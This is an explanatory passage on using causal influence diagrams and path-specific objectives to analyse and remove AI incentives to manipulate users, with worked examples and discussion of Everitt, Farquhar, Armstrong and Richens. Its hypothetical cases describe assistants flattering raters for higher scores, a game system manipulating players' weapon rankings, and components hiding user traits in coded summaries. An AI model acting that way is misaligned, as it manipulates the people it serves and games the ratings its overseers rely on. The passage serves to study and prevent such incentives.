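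A second pair in the appendix differs only in the direction of one arrow. Suppose lonely users prefer warm answers, other users prefer brisk ones, and the lonely users are exactly those who write at night. The assistant sees the time and gives warm answers at night. If loneliness keeps people awake, making a user lonely would change when they write and therefore how the assistant answers, so loneliness has a response incentive. If staying up late makes people lonely, changing their loneliness would not change when they write, so it has no response incentive. The assistant is counterfactually fair to lonely users in the second case but not in the first, although it gives each user the same answers in both.

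The value of knowing the time is the same in both cases. Everitt and colleagues' results about the value of information hold even if the arrows represent only statistical dependence. Their other incentive concepts need causal arrows, and their paper *Incentives from a causal perspective* concludes that a full incentive analysis is impossible without a causal model.

A developer checking for instrumental control incentives should usually include an arrow when unsure whether it belongs in the diagram. An extra arrow can create a path but cannot remove one, so at worst the developer fails to rule out an incentive that does not exist. Omitting a real arrow can lead the developer to rule out an incentive that does exist.

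Errors in information links matter more when the developer is checking for response incentives. If the diagram wrongly shows the assistant observing a user's susceptibility directly, the user's messages become nonrequisite, because they add no further information about the rating. The developer would then conclude that the assistant has no need to respond to the messages, when it actually depends on them.

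### Missing nodes

Suppose the 4-point charm bonus has two parts. Flattery makes raters trust the assistant more, which adds 1 point, and puts them in a better mood, which adds 3. A developer who has thought only of trust trains the assistant on a path-specific objective that fills in the trust a plain answer would have produced. The table shows the result, along with the alternatives:

| What the objective fills in | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
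|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 9 |
| Trust only | 7 | 8 |
| Mood only | 7 | 6 |
| Trust and mood | 7 | 5 |

With only trust filled in, the assistant still flatters, because flattering scores 8 points and not flattering scores 7. The developer can correctly say that the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on trust.

This omission is hard to notice because the developer's diagram still predicts ratings accurately. Its arrow from the answer to the rating includes both the quality of the answer and its effect on mood. In the discussion of *Counterfactual control incentives*, one commenter warned that an arrow can hide variables that the agent has an incentive to control. Another pointed out that a path through a node can always be replaced with a single arrow without changing the model's predictions. The number of nodes is therefore a choice about the level of detail, and the developer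 can't find out by testing predictive accuracy that the chosen level is too coarse for the objective.

Leaving out a common cause can also mislead. The definition of a structural causal model requires the unmodelled factors to be independent, so anything that affects two variables needs its own node. Suppose 60% of raters are grumpy and take 4 points off every rating. Flattery charms only the grumpy raters, and charm adds 4 points. Flattering answers then get $5 - 4 + 4 = 5$ from the charmed raters and 5 from everyone else. Flattery beats plain answers, by 5 to an average of 4.6, only because of charm. But a developer who overlooks grumpiness will conclude that charm makes no difference, because charmed and uncharmed raters give flattering answers the same rating.

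### Deciding what to draw

Farquhar and colleagues list the choice of nodes among the obstacles to using their method, because it is often unclear how to divide a real situation into variables. For example, a user may trust an assistant because it was right last week or because it praised their poetry. If the diagram has a single node for trust, the designer has to count both effects or neither, and splitting the node in two requires measuring each kind of trust separately.

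Someone must also decide which nodes are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision, and more data about users would not settle it.

The designer must then be able to observe the delicate state, at least in part. This is hard for beliefs and moods, so a developer might use a proxy, such as exclamation marks in the user's next message. Suppose 40% of charmed raters use them. An objective that replaces the recorded mood with a neutral one removes the bonus for these raters but leaves it for the other 60%. Flattery then scores $0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 9 = 7.4$, which is still more than 7. The objective also gives the assistant an incentive to prefer compliments that please people without making them exclaim.

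### Loops and changing structures

A user's states of mind often influence each other. For example, a cheerful user becomes more trusting, which makes them more cheerful. A causal influence diagram cannot contain loops, so the designer needs separate nodes for mood and trust at each time step, must choose how long a step is, and must cut the paths through every copy of a delicate variable.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that relationships that change are also hard to represent in causal diagrams. For example, a chatbot may have no way to reach a user's family until the user gives it access to their email. A diagram drawn before then would lack the path from the chatbot's decision through the family's advice to the user's rating. The designer can include the path from the start, as a possibility that depends on access, but only if they think of it.

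### Filling in later decisions

The main definitions cover a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for a long task. To analyse one turn of a conversation instead, we have to assume a policy for each later turn. The later decisions then become ordinary chance nodes, and the single-decision definitions apply.

The answer can depend on the policy we assume. Suppose an assistant answers a question, and a separate program then decides whether to ask the user for a bonus rating. Asking adds 4 points if the answer was flattering, because the user has become fond of the assistant, and otherwise subtracts 1:

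| | Program does not ask | Program asks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 7 | 6 |
| Flattering answer | 5 | 9 |

If we assume that the program never asks, the user's fondness doesn't affect the score, so the assistant has no incentive to influence it and answers plainly. If we assume that the program always asks, the assistant does have this incentive, so it flatters the user.

If the program can see which answer the user received, it will ask after flattery and stay silent after a plain answer, so the assistant should flatter. If the program cannot see the answer, plain answers and silence are a stable combination because changing either one alone lowers the score. A developer who assumes the program will keep its current policy would then find no incentive to flatter, but further training of both parts together could lead to flattery and asking, the combination worth 9.

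A graph is *soluble* if later decisions have access to all the important information from earlier ones. For soluble graphs, a complete graphical test identifies which observations can be worth having. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) study insoluble graphs in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*.

In the simplest example, one decision-maker sees a coin toss and makes a choice. A second sees only that choice and scores 1 point for correctly guessing how the coin landed. The first choice does not directly affect the score, but it can encode the result of the toss, which raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1. No earlier criterion could determine from the graph whether the second decision-maker might need to see the first one's choice. An AI component that summarises users for another component could also pass on coded information about their susceptibility,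 much as the loan-application model hid nationality in the tone of its summaries.

Carey and colleagues prove that one requirement of the leading candidate for a general test is necessary, but it is not known whether the whole test is complete. When there are several decisions, intentional manipulation requires a path through the manipulated variable, and the observation that precedes each later decision on that path must be worth having. A better test of whether observations are worth having would therefore rule out manipulation in more systems.

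*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends structural causal influence models. Its models can limit which decisions are possible and include inputs without a specified probability distribution. Modellers can build a large model from smaller ones and repeat a model over time. They can also represent how an agent forms memories, without assuming that it updates its beliefs rationally. This would suit a chatbot that keeps only a short summary of each conversation. The framework covers a single agent so far, and Benthall and Lujan designed it mainly to simulate economic and computing systems.

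### When experiments cannot settle an effect

Even with a correct diagram, a designer still has to estimate the path-specific objective. In the rated-answer example, experiments are enough. If $a$ is the answer under consideration and $\bar a$ is the default, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U_{a,\,H_{\bar a}}] = \sum_h \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid do(D = a,\, H = h)\,]\; P(H = h \mid do(D = \bar a)).$$

One experiment measures how often each mood follows the default answer. Another measures how people in each mood rate the answer $a$, which requires setting their mood independently of the answer.

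Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when this approach fails. Suppose we want the effect of a decision on an outcome along some paths (the kept ones) but not others (the cut ones). No set of experiments can determine this effect if there is a variable $R$ such that

- a kept path runs from the decision to $R$;
- a kept path runs from $R$ to the outcome;
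- a cut path also runs from $R$ to the outcome.

If there is no such variable and there are no hidden common causes, experiments can determine the effect. Farquhar and colleagues restate this condition with an extra "no" that reverses its meaning, but their example fits the original.

Avin and colleagues call $R$ a *recanting witness*, because the calculation must give it one value on the kept path and another on the cut path. Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics used to treat it. To work out how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT, we need to know whether the same patient would get pneumonia with the drug *and* whether they would get it without. A trial cannot show both, because each patient either gets the drug or doesn't.

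A similar problem can arise with a chatbot. Suppose an explanation affects whether a user understands a topic, and users trust the assistant exactly when they understand. The designer wants to count the effect of understanding on the rating, except for the part that comes through trust. The assistant can give a plain explanation worth 7 points or an illustrated one worth 8, with 4 more points if the user both understands the topic and trusts the assistant. Each explanation works for half of users.

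These facts leave open whether both explanations work for the *same* half. With the plain explanation as the default, the path-specific scores are:

| | Plain explanation | Illustrated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both work for the same users | $7 + 2 = 9$ | $8 + 2 = 10$ |
| They work for opposite halves | $7 + 2 = 9$ | $8 + 0 = 8$ |

In the second row, the users who understand the illustrated explanation would not have understood the plain one, so the objective assigns them no trust and they never add the 4 points. Every experiment on explanations, understanding and trust would give the same results in both cases, so the designer cannot learn from experiments which explanation the objective favours.

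This problem is common in longer interactions. According to Farquhar and colleagues, experiments can identify their path-specific effects only over a single time step. After that, the robust part of the state affects the later robust state along a path that is kept and the later delicate state along a path that is cut.

However, Avin and colleagues note that the effect can be identified in linear models despite a recanting witness. For instance, if understanding and trust each added 2 points separately, only the averages would matter, and the illustrated explanation would score 10 in both cases. In a simulator, a designer can assume how the two hypothetical outcomes are related, or run the same simulated person twice with the same random numbers. Farquhar and colleagues add that milder assumptions sometimes give upper and lower bounds.

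A poor estimate does not by itself restore the incentive to influence the delicate state. In the example, the designer may end up with the worse explanation, but the assistant still gains nothing by changing anyone's trust.

### The sword and the mace

*Counterfactual control incentives*, by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, objects that an objective of this kind can leave an agent's behaviour unchanged. In their example, an AI system chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game to increase the game's weapon sales. By matching a new player with a stronger one who has an expensive weapon, it can make the loser think that the weapon decided the fight.

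To prevent this, the designers reward the system for the purchases it predicts players would make if they still ranked the weapons as they did before the fight. In the first version of the game, players choose between a longsword and a flashy, more expensive sword, and they know at first that the two are equally good. Whichever sword the opponent uses, players learn that swords are useful. Using the original ranking, the system predicts that players would buy the cheaper sword in either case, so it gains nothing by changing their ranking.

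In the second version, the expensive weapon is a mace. It is as good as the longsword, but players use it differently. A player who loses to a mace starts to overrate maces and also learns how to fight with one. Adding prices of 5 and 20 coins for illustration, the possibilities are:

| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player learns | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Equal | Longsword, 5 coins |
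| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | Mace, 20 coins |
| Mace | Mace | Equal | Never observed |

The objective depends on the last row, which never occurs. One theory is that players buy the weapon they rank highest, or the cheaper one if they rank them equally. Another is that players buy the weapon they have learned to use. The data fit both theories equally well. Under the first, the system predicts a sale of 5 coins in the last row and has no reason to choose the opponent with the mace. Under the second, it predicts a sale of 20 coins and continues exactly as before.

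Armstrong and Gorman expect this problem whenever the variable that the designers fill in shares information with one that they leave alone. More data may help, but perhaps not in the way the designers want, because the few players whose ranking stays the same after losing to a mace may be unusual. One might be an artist who ignores the fight and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on what artists buy.

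Everitt replied in the comments that an agent without a control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect. He said that he and his co-authors had added "instrumental" to the concept's name to make this clear. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave *as if* it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Everitt agreed there might be subtleties here.

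Everitt's reply is correct about the definition. If the system's predictions ignore rankings, it gains nothing by changing them, and it would get no credit for a trick that changed players' rankings without teaching them a skill. But the designers wanted to stop the system from profiting by changing rankings. If rankings are what really sell maces, it still profits that way, but attributes the profit to skill.

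The designers could test the two theories by teaching some players to use a mace while convincing them that it is no better than a sword. This would work if the fight changes skill and ranking separately. One commenter redrew the diagram with an arrow between skill and ranking. If learning to use a mace is part of what makes players rank it higher, skill meets Avin and colleagues' condition for a recanting witness, because it affects purchases both directly, along a kept path, and through ranking, along a cut path. In that case, even experiments could not, in general, determine the value of the objective.

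The same commenter found a missing arrow in the original diagram. An opponent who steals all the player's possessions also increases sales, because the player has to replace them, even if skill and ranking stay the same.

Another response is to fill in skill as well as ranking, so that the objective no longer depends on the strange case in which only one of them changes. The designers could keep splitting further variables off the direct arrow and filling them in too. But each step leaves the system with fewer ways to increase sales, and the commenter remarked that choosing opponents at random would get the same result more simply.

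Armstrong and Gorman describe a different kind of counterfactual, about a random future event that the agent's decisions cannot affect. Such an event shares no information with anything the agent can change now, so the designers need not list everything they are holding fixed.

The commenter who redrew the diagram also doubted that a recommender system could get enough data to model users' original opinions. Showing each user only one post would work in principle, but it might leave too little data for good recommendations.

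### The designer, the world and the agent

A designer's diagram may differ from the world and from what the agent believes, and these two differences matter for different reasons. Suppose a designer thinks an automatic checker scores every answer, but a contractor has people score the difficult ones. Training then rewards flattery on difficult questions, because an answer can affect its score through the rater's mood, a path missing from the designer's diagram.

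If the people leave and the checker scores everything, an assistant that plans its answers and still believes that people are judging them may continue to flatter. We would use a diagram of the assistant's beliefs to predict its next answer, and a diagram of the real scoring process to predict what further training will do.

It would help if capable agents had to learn accurate causal models and researchers could extract them. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result of this kind for agents that continue to choose well after many different changes to their environment, given that they know what has changed. Such an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything upstream of its utility. For almost all decision problems, the model is exact if the agent is optimal, and the model's error grows in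 proportion to small errors in the agent's performance.

The proof uses the point at which the agent's decision changes. The earlier assistant should tell a joke instead of giving a plain answer if more than half of raters are cheerful. Suppose we tell it that we will cheer up a randomly chosen share of raters, and it switches to jokes when that share reaches a quarter. If $h$ is the share who are cheerful without our help, then $\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 h = \tfrac12$, so $h$ is one third. We can therefore infer how the assistant expects raters to feel from its choice of answer alone.

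The raters' mood in this example does not depend on the answer. The theorem requires this, because it assumes that the agent's decision has no effect on anything else that affects its utility. It therefore excludes cases where a flattering answer affects the rating by changing the rater's mood. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since they made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. Even then, the reconstructed model would cover only causes of the utility, so an agent need not have learned about harm to people that never affects its score.

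Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow the agent to influence its environment. Their agents pursue goals made up of as many as $n$ steps, and succeed with at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible probability. From such an agent's choices, one can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

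$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. For an agent that handles goals of 101 steps with half the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.1 when $P$ is one half. When $P$ is 0.02, the error can be as large as 0.028, which is more than $P$ itself, so such an agent might treat a reaction that occurs in 2% of cases as impossible.

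The guarantee does not hold for agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer nothing about these probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one. An assistant trained on ratings of single answers may be such an agent, and may flatter people without having any model of them that researchers could extract from its choices.

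Their theorem also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, but nobody sees the complete state of a user. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments, agents that randomise and less general agents. Randomised agents still have to represent their environment, but the model one can extract from them is less accurate.

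Richens and Everitt argue that such results answer a common complaint about causal definitions of intention, manipulation and incentives, that the necessary causal models are too hard to learn. If a capable agent has already learned one, researchers could elicit it. This would help with missing arrows but not with recanting witnesses, because the elicited models describe the effects of interventions, and the recanting witness problem remains even when those effects are perfectly known.

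Language models can also produce a diagram when asked, as in the 2025 work on causal influence prompting. The diagram is itself an output of the model and may leave out a path that the model's behaviour exploits, particularly if training rewarded the behaviour without the model ever reasoning about it. A developer could check the diagram against the behaviour by telling the model that flattery no longer affects the rating. If its answers stay the same, the arrow it drew from mood to rating probably does not explain why it flatters.

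### Arrows that designers control

Everitt and colleagues concede that their analysis requires knowing the causal relationships, but point out that many of these follow directly from how designers build the agent and its objective. Designers decide what the agent observes and what goes into its score. For example, an engineer can confirm that a reward model is frozen by checking how the training program computes the score and where its data come from, without knowing how flattery works on people.

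This defence works best for conclusions that depend only on a missing arrow into the score. It is weaker for a path-specific objective that keeps a person's rating and removes only the effect of their mood. Designers can substitute a neutral mood, but they still have to find out how a person in that mood would have rated the flattery.
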